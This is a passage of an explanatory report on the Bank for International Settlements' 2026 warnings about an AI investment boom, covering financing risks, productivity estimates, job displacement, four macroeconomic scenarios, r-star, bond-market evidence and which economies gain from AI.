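The main argument against the warning is that AI revenues may grow fast enough to pay for the investment. In July, Goswami (2026) accepted in *The AI Investment Cycle* that investment was far ahead of revenue, but argued that this was not unusual and not necessarily irrational or disastrous. He agreed with much of the BIS's diagnosis, including its points about circular financing and the pressure on each large firm to keep investing.

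Later revenue figures partly support the optimists. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

That is still small compared with the investment. If the five firms spend about $760 billion in 2026 and the equipment lasts five years, it will cost them roughly $150 billion a year before they pay for electricity, staff or interest. The comparison is rough, since the hyperscalers also earn money from AI through other customers and their own products, and the two developers pay them part of their own revenue. But the $150 billion a year is for 2026's investment alone, and revenue would have to keep growing quickly to pay for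 several such years.

Fast growth also makes the boom safer only if it exceeds what the firms expected when they committed the money. In the textbook contest, firms that expect a prize twice as large spend twice as much, and they still lose money if the prize falls more than 20% short of what they expected. Todd found that forecasters had mostly expected too little of AI, but that company leaders, whose expectations determine capex, had been slightly too optimistic.

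Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Because a company does not have to repay its shareholders, raising money this way leaves it less fragile than borrowing would. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week but stood about 45% above it by 4 December. These swings suggest that investors are far from sure what the company is worth, and a high share price does not show whether their optimism is justified.

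Other evidence since June supports the BIS's concern. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported in August that economists writing on the ECB's blog considered a correction in share valuations "likely", though a correction can be much milder than a bust. In October, the BIS staff paper *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of capital spending on AI. Revenues have grown too, which makes a disappointment less likely, but the additional debt would make one more damaging.

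Hernández de Cos allowed for a good outcome when he repeated the warning in Mumbai in September. "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead," he said, adding that its scale and speed and the weight of expected returns warranted some caution. The evidence supports such caution better than it would support a forecast of a crash.

### What the BIS wants regulators to do

Most of the remedies the BIS proposed in June would limit the damage from a bust but do little to restrain the hyperscalers' spending. It urged countries to finish implementing Basel III and to resist broad deregulation of banks. It also wanted non-banks that take similar risks to face comparable rules. Open-ended funds, whose investors can ask for their money back, would have to manage their cash more strictly, and lenders would have to leave a minimum safety margin when they accept securities as collateral.

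In his April interview, Hernández de Cos said that the reforms after the 2008 crisis aimed to keep certain risks off banks' balance sheets, and that it can be welcome for other investors to bear those risks if they are willing and able. But private credit funds disclose so little that regulators can hardly judge whether investors are able to bear the risks of AI lending. The BIS therefore called for more detailed reporting of the funds' loans, borrowing and ties to banks.

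## Growth, jobs, inflation and interest rates, from the June report to the Mumbai speech

On 10 September 2026, at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, Hernández de Cos gave what appears to be his fullest statement on AI. He discussed how AI is changing the world economy, which economies stand to gain, and what this means for central banks. He said that the objectives of monetary policy remain the same, but that AI makes the economy harder to interpret.

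### Why the economy becomes harder to read

To judge whether an economy is overheating, a central bank compares output with potential output, the amount the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Suppose the two start out equal and output then grows by 3% in a year. Whether the bank should raise interest rates depends on how much potential output has grown. If AI has raised it by 3% as well, there is no reason to raise rates. If it has grown by only 2%, and the rest of the growth comes from a rush to build data centres, demand has run ahead of supply and inflation will probably rise.

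Central banks have always had this problem, but AI affects demand, supply and financial markets at the same time. The investment boom and higher share prices add to demand now, while productivity gains add to supply later and by an unknown amount. Hernández de Cos warned that this could lead to larger errors in estimating potential output and r-star, the natural rate of interest.

Inflation may therefore rise before it falls. In BIS Bulletin 130, published in July, Aldasoro and colleagues noted that AI tends to be inflationary in standard economic models, because households that expect higher incomes start spending before the money arrives. The effect weakens, and may reverse, if people save more because they fear for their jobs. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that AI demand had already made memory chips much more expensive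 and that this was raising the prices of consumer electronics.

National figures can also be misleading. Export prices for AI-related goods have risen, so the incomes of chip exporters such as Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have grown by more than their GDP, which measures volumes. In Korea, five firms earned about 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. A central bank that looked only at Korea's total exports could easily overestimate how well the other firms are doing.

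### From faster tasks to a more productive economy

Hernández de Cos called the recent evidence on productivity compelling. In the task studies he cited, generative AI raised productivity by 10–65% and saved roughly 20–50% of the time spent on work such as coding, consulting and professional writing. Less experienced workers generally gained more than senior colleagues. Estimates for the whole economy are far smaller. Aldasoro and colleagues collected six of them, from 2023 to 2026, in the annex to Bulletin 130. The median was an extra 0.48 percentage points a year of total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that does not come from extra labour or capital.

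Arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%, those tasks make up 20% of all costs in the economy, and half of all firms adopt AI over ten years. The total saving is 3% of costs (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.3 percentage points a year.

The outcome also depends on how firms adjust. Hernández de Cos pointed to frictions in adopting AI and to the need for labour and capital to move to where AI makes them most productive. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time adds little to output if the contract waits just as long for approval. Firms may also have to reorganise and train their staff before they benefit, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

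The median estimate of half a percentage point is probably too low for today's AI. Five of the six estimates date from 2025 or earlier, and the task studies mostly tested models much weaker than current ones. In the example above, if AI could halve the cost of tasks that make up 40% of all costs, the gain would be about one percentage point a year with no change in adoption.

He also cited preliminary evidence that labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 in economies that were better prepared for AI that year. The comparison in the annex covers 19 advanced economies over two years. Well-prepared countries differ from the others in many ways besides AI, so the correlation is weak evidence that AI caused the faster growth.

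### Jobs

Hernández de Cos said that AI had displaced few workers so far, though there were early signs of displacement in customer support, programming and administrative work. Many firms were waiting to see how reliable and costly AI would be. But in recent earnings calls with investors, nearly 80% of firms discussed plans to automate production and replace labour.

BIS staff used a language model to classify these calls, and they counted potential as well as actual reductions in labour. Executives also have reason to sound ambitious about AI to investors. The figure is therefore better evidence of what companies intend than of how many jobs will be lost.

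Employment data offer some support. Aldasoro and colleagues found that by the third quarter of 2025, employment in the US sectors most exposed to AI had grown about 0.8 percentage points less than in the least exposed. Unemployment rose by 0.75 points between 2023 and 2025 in countries well prepared for AI and was flat in the others. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. The researchers measured a sector's exposure by the share of data scientists in its workforce, which may mostly pick out technology-heavy industries with other reasons to slow hiring. They also suggested that AI may make it harder to match unemployed workers with vacancies, but their annex links weaker matching to the countries least prepared for AI.

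His remedy was to retrain workers so that AI helps them instead of replacing them. Retraining can work for a clerk whose tasks disappear if other suitable work remains. In June, however, the BIS had warned that AI competes directly with human cognitive abilities, which may leave displaced workers with fewer tasks to move into. Retraining may matter most for informal workers, who are numerous in developing countries, but Hernández de Cos noted that they typically have the least social protection and the most limited access to training.

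### The four scenarios in the June report

For the longer term he relied on a model in Box C of the June report, based on a then unpublished paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, who also wrote the BIS paper on the AI investment race. The model divides households into workers, who spend most of any extra income, and owners of capital, who save more of it. Production consists of many tasks, and AI can take over a rising share of them. Firms decide whether to innovate or automate another task based on expected profits, which depend partly on how much consumers can spend. The BIS produced four scenarios by varying how much AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer demand.

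In the business-as-usual scenario, production still depends on human labour. Output keeps growing at its historical rate of 2% a year, r-star stays at its pre-AI level, and AI adds no lasting pressure on inflation. In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos described only the other three scenarios.

In the bounded productivity boost scenario, growth rises permanently by a constant margin. The BIS said that no such shift had occurred since the Industrial Revolution. Because capital becomes more productive, firms want to invest more, and r-star rises. Inflation pressure also rises if people spend more in anticipation of higher productivity. Workers keep a larger share of national income than in the two remaining scenarios.

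In the transformative AI scenario, AI improves itself and growth keeps accelerating. Machines do so much of the work that labour's share of income falls towards zero. R-star and inflation pressure rise, as they do under the bounded boost.

The demand bottleneck scenario also begins with faster growth, a higher r-star and more inflation pressure, but automation moves income from workers to owners. If $100 billion moves from workers who would have spent 90% of it to owners who spend 50%, consumer spending falls by $40 billion. The owners can invest their savings in more AI, which supports demand for a time. Eventually firms see too few customers to justify automating the next task. As Hernández de Cos put it, "Every displaced worker is also a lost consumer." Growth then drops below its historical trend, r-star falls below its pre-AI level and inflation pressure turns negative. Labour's share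 of income falls less than under transformative AI but more than in the other two scenarios.

The half-point productivity estimate does not clearly match any of the four. Economists usually make such estimates for about ten years. An extra half a point a year for a decade would leave output about 5% higher, after which growth could return to its old rate. According to Liberty Street Economics, the critical question is whether AI brings a one-time rise of this kind or a lasting increase in growth, because the answer determines what happens to potential output and r-star.

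### What a moving r-star does to policy

Suppose r-star is 1% and the central bank holds its real (inflation-adjusted) policy rate at 1%. If r-star rises to 1.5%, policy becomes half a point too loose. If it falls to 0.5%, policy becomes half a point too tight and reduces employment.

In the demand bottleneck, a central bank could make both mistakes in turn. If it raised its real rate to 1.5% only after r-star had fallen to 0.5%, policy would be one percentage point too tight just as workers were losing income. Aldasoro and colleagues suggested that central banks move gradually and base their decisions on the data. This keeps them from overreacting to one surprising figure, but they would respond too late if AI changed the economy quickly.

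Better estimates are unlikely to solve the problem soon. In a presentation at a Bank of England conference, *What next for r\*?*, Rachel (2026) put r-star in advanced economies at about 0.6%, with a central range of 0–1.2%. That range is wider than the gap between the high and low cases in the example.

### Would supply or demand limit growth?

Much research on growth under advanced AI looks for limits on the supply side. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth and reduce labour's share of income. Automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

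The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose work the BIS also used, emphasise weak links. If a job consists of ten one-hour steps and AI completes nine of them instantly, the job still takes an hour, so output per worker can rise at most tenfold until somebody speeds up the last step. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an essay on their paper, objects that their model treats innovation as a general improvement across all tasks, when in practice firms would have strong incentives to aim it at the bottlenecks.

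According to the BIS, these accounts assume that consumer demand keeps up with supply. Its model usefully drops that assumption, but the demand bottleneck depends on other strong assumptions. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* tested a similar argument and concluded that output would shrink only under extreme conditions, although weaker demand could keep growth towards the low end of current forecasts. This is compatible with the BIS scenario, in which growth falls below its trend.

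Governments and central banks could also prevent the demand bottleneck. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) likewise found that automation can cause a slump by moving income away from workers. They also found that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom, though with some difficulty. Governments could also tax the owners' gains and give the money to households that would spend it.

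Not every model predicts a fall in r-star when owners gain at workers' expense. In Rachel's pessimistic scenario, r-star rises even though AI adds only 0.25 percentage points a year to growth and capital's share of income goes up by four points.

### What bond markets suggest

In the BIS model, r-star rises at least initially in every scenario except business as usual. If investors expected this, good news about AI should push up long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. The July 2026 version of the paper examines US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on the website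 Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner.

In simple economic models, people who expect to be much richer save less today, which raises interest rates. A fall in rates would therefore mean that investors expected slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome such as human extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, a large revision for a single release.

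They also discussed explanations that fit with faster growth. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, and those savings would push interest rates down. Caballero (2026) developed a version of this argument in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. Kung and Paron argued in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise US tax revenue far more than government spending. Government debt would then become safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it.

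The savings explanation resembles the demand bottleneck because in both, income moves to people who spend less of it. But the timing differs, since r-star rises at first in the bottleneck, whereas yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities around the releases that brought general AI closer.

The findings are a good reason to doubt that AI is sure to raise r-star, but they do not show that it will lower it. Across all 30 releases, the declines are statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 trading days on either side once Andrews and Farboodi correct for testing many bonds at once. They also cite Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Yields also include compensation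 for risk, so they are an imperfect guide to r-star.

### Is transformative AI still only a possibility?

In June the BIS called the transformative scenario "a possibility rather than a present reality". Five months later, the independent evaluator METR published evidence on one part of that scenario, AI that speeds up its own development, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

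*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. About 80% of the current acceleration was tentatively attributed to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

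Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. She noted that Anthropic had said earlier that week, in the S-1 filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

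AI is therefore already speeding up its own improvement, at least at one leading company. The BIS's description still holds for the economy as a whole, where AI has displaced few workers and growth has not exploded. Automating research may not transform the economy unless machines can also take over production, according to Trammell and Korinek's result. But faster progress in AI could leave central banks less time to prepare than the BIS's charts, which run to 2060, might suggest.

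Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled a shorter period, from 2026 to 2030, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and barely raises unemployment. They also modelled substantial and extreme change. A central bank setting interest rates over the next few years would find these scenarios more useful than a projection for 2060.

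### Which economies gain

In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos said that an economy's gains depend on how well it can use AI and on its role in producing it. For the first point, he relied on a study of 56 economies and 16 industries by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*. They found that industries more exposed to AI grow faster in countries better prepared for it. The International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness gives equal weight to four areas: digital infrastructure; skills and labour policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics.

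Using the same method, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that AI's short-term effect on growth averages 0.42 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.24 in emerging ones. Both figures are relative to Cambodia, the least prepared country in the sample, so they measure differences between countries, not the total gain from AI. The effect is larger in advanced economies largely because finance, professional services and information services have benefited most from generative AI so far, while many emerging economies depend more on farming and manufacturing.

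Citing BIS Bulletin 121, Hernández de Cos stressed that emerging economies differ greatly in how prepared they are for AI. China and several Middle Eastern economies are among the best prepared in the world, while many poorer countries lack basic digital infrastructure. He placed India in between and saw an opportunity for it to catch up by building on its public digital systems. Better preparation will help India most in industries where AI is already useful, such as its large outsourcing sector, although many jobs there are also relatively easy to automate.

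He divided the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and applications. High fixed costs and economies of scale favour a few very large companies, which are the subject of BIS Bulletin 122. These companies are concentrated in the United States, China, Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands, and the largest operate in several layers at once.

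A country that relies on these companies is vulnerable if they raise prices or withdraw access, but building its own chips and foundation models would duplicate enormous costs. Hernández de Cos advised governments to find the part of the chain where their economy can create the most value. For many smaller economies, he suggested applications for local conditions, models adapted to local needs and languages, and specialised data.

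This is sensible advice on costs, but it does not guarantee a large share of the profits. By his own account, chip exporters have gained from rising prices while countries that import AI equipment have paid more. A company that builds a local-language service on a foreign model must also pay the model's owner, who can raise the price or launch a competing service. The strategy is more promising if the local company can switch between several suppliers of similar models, and if it has data or customers that those suppliers cannot easily reach.
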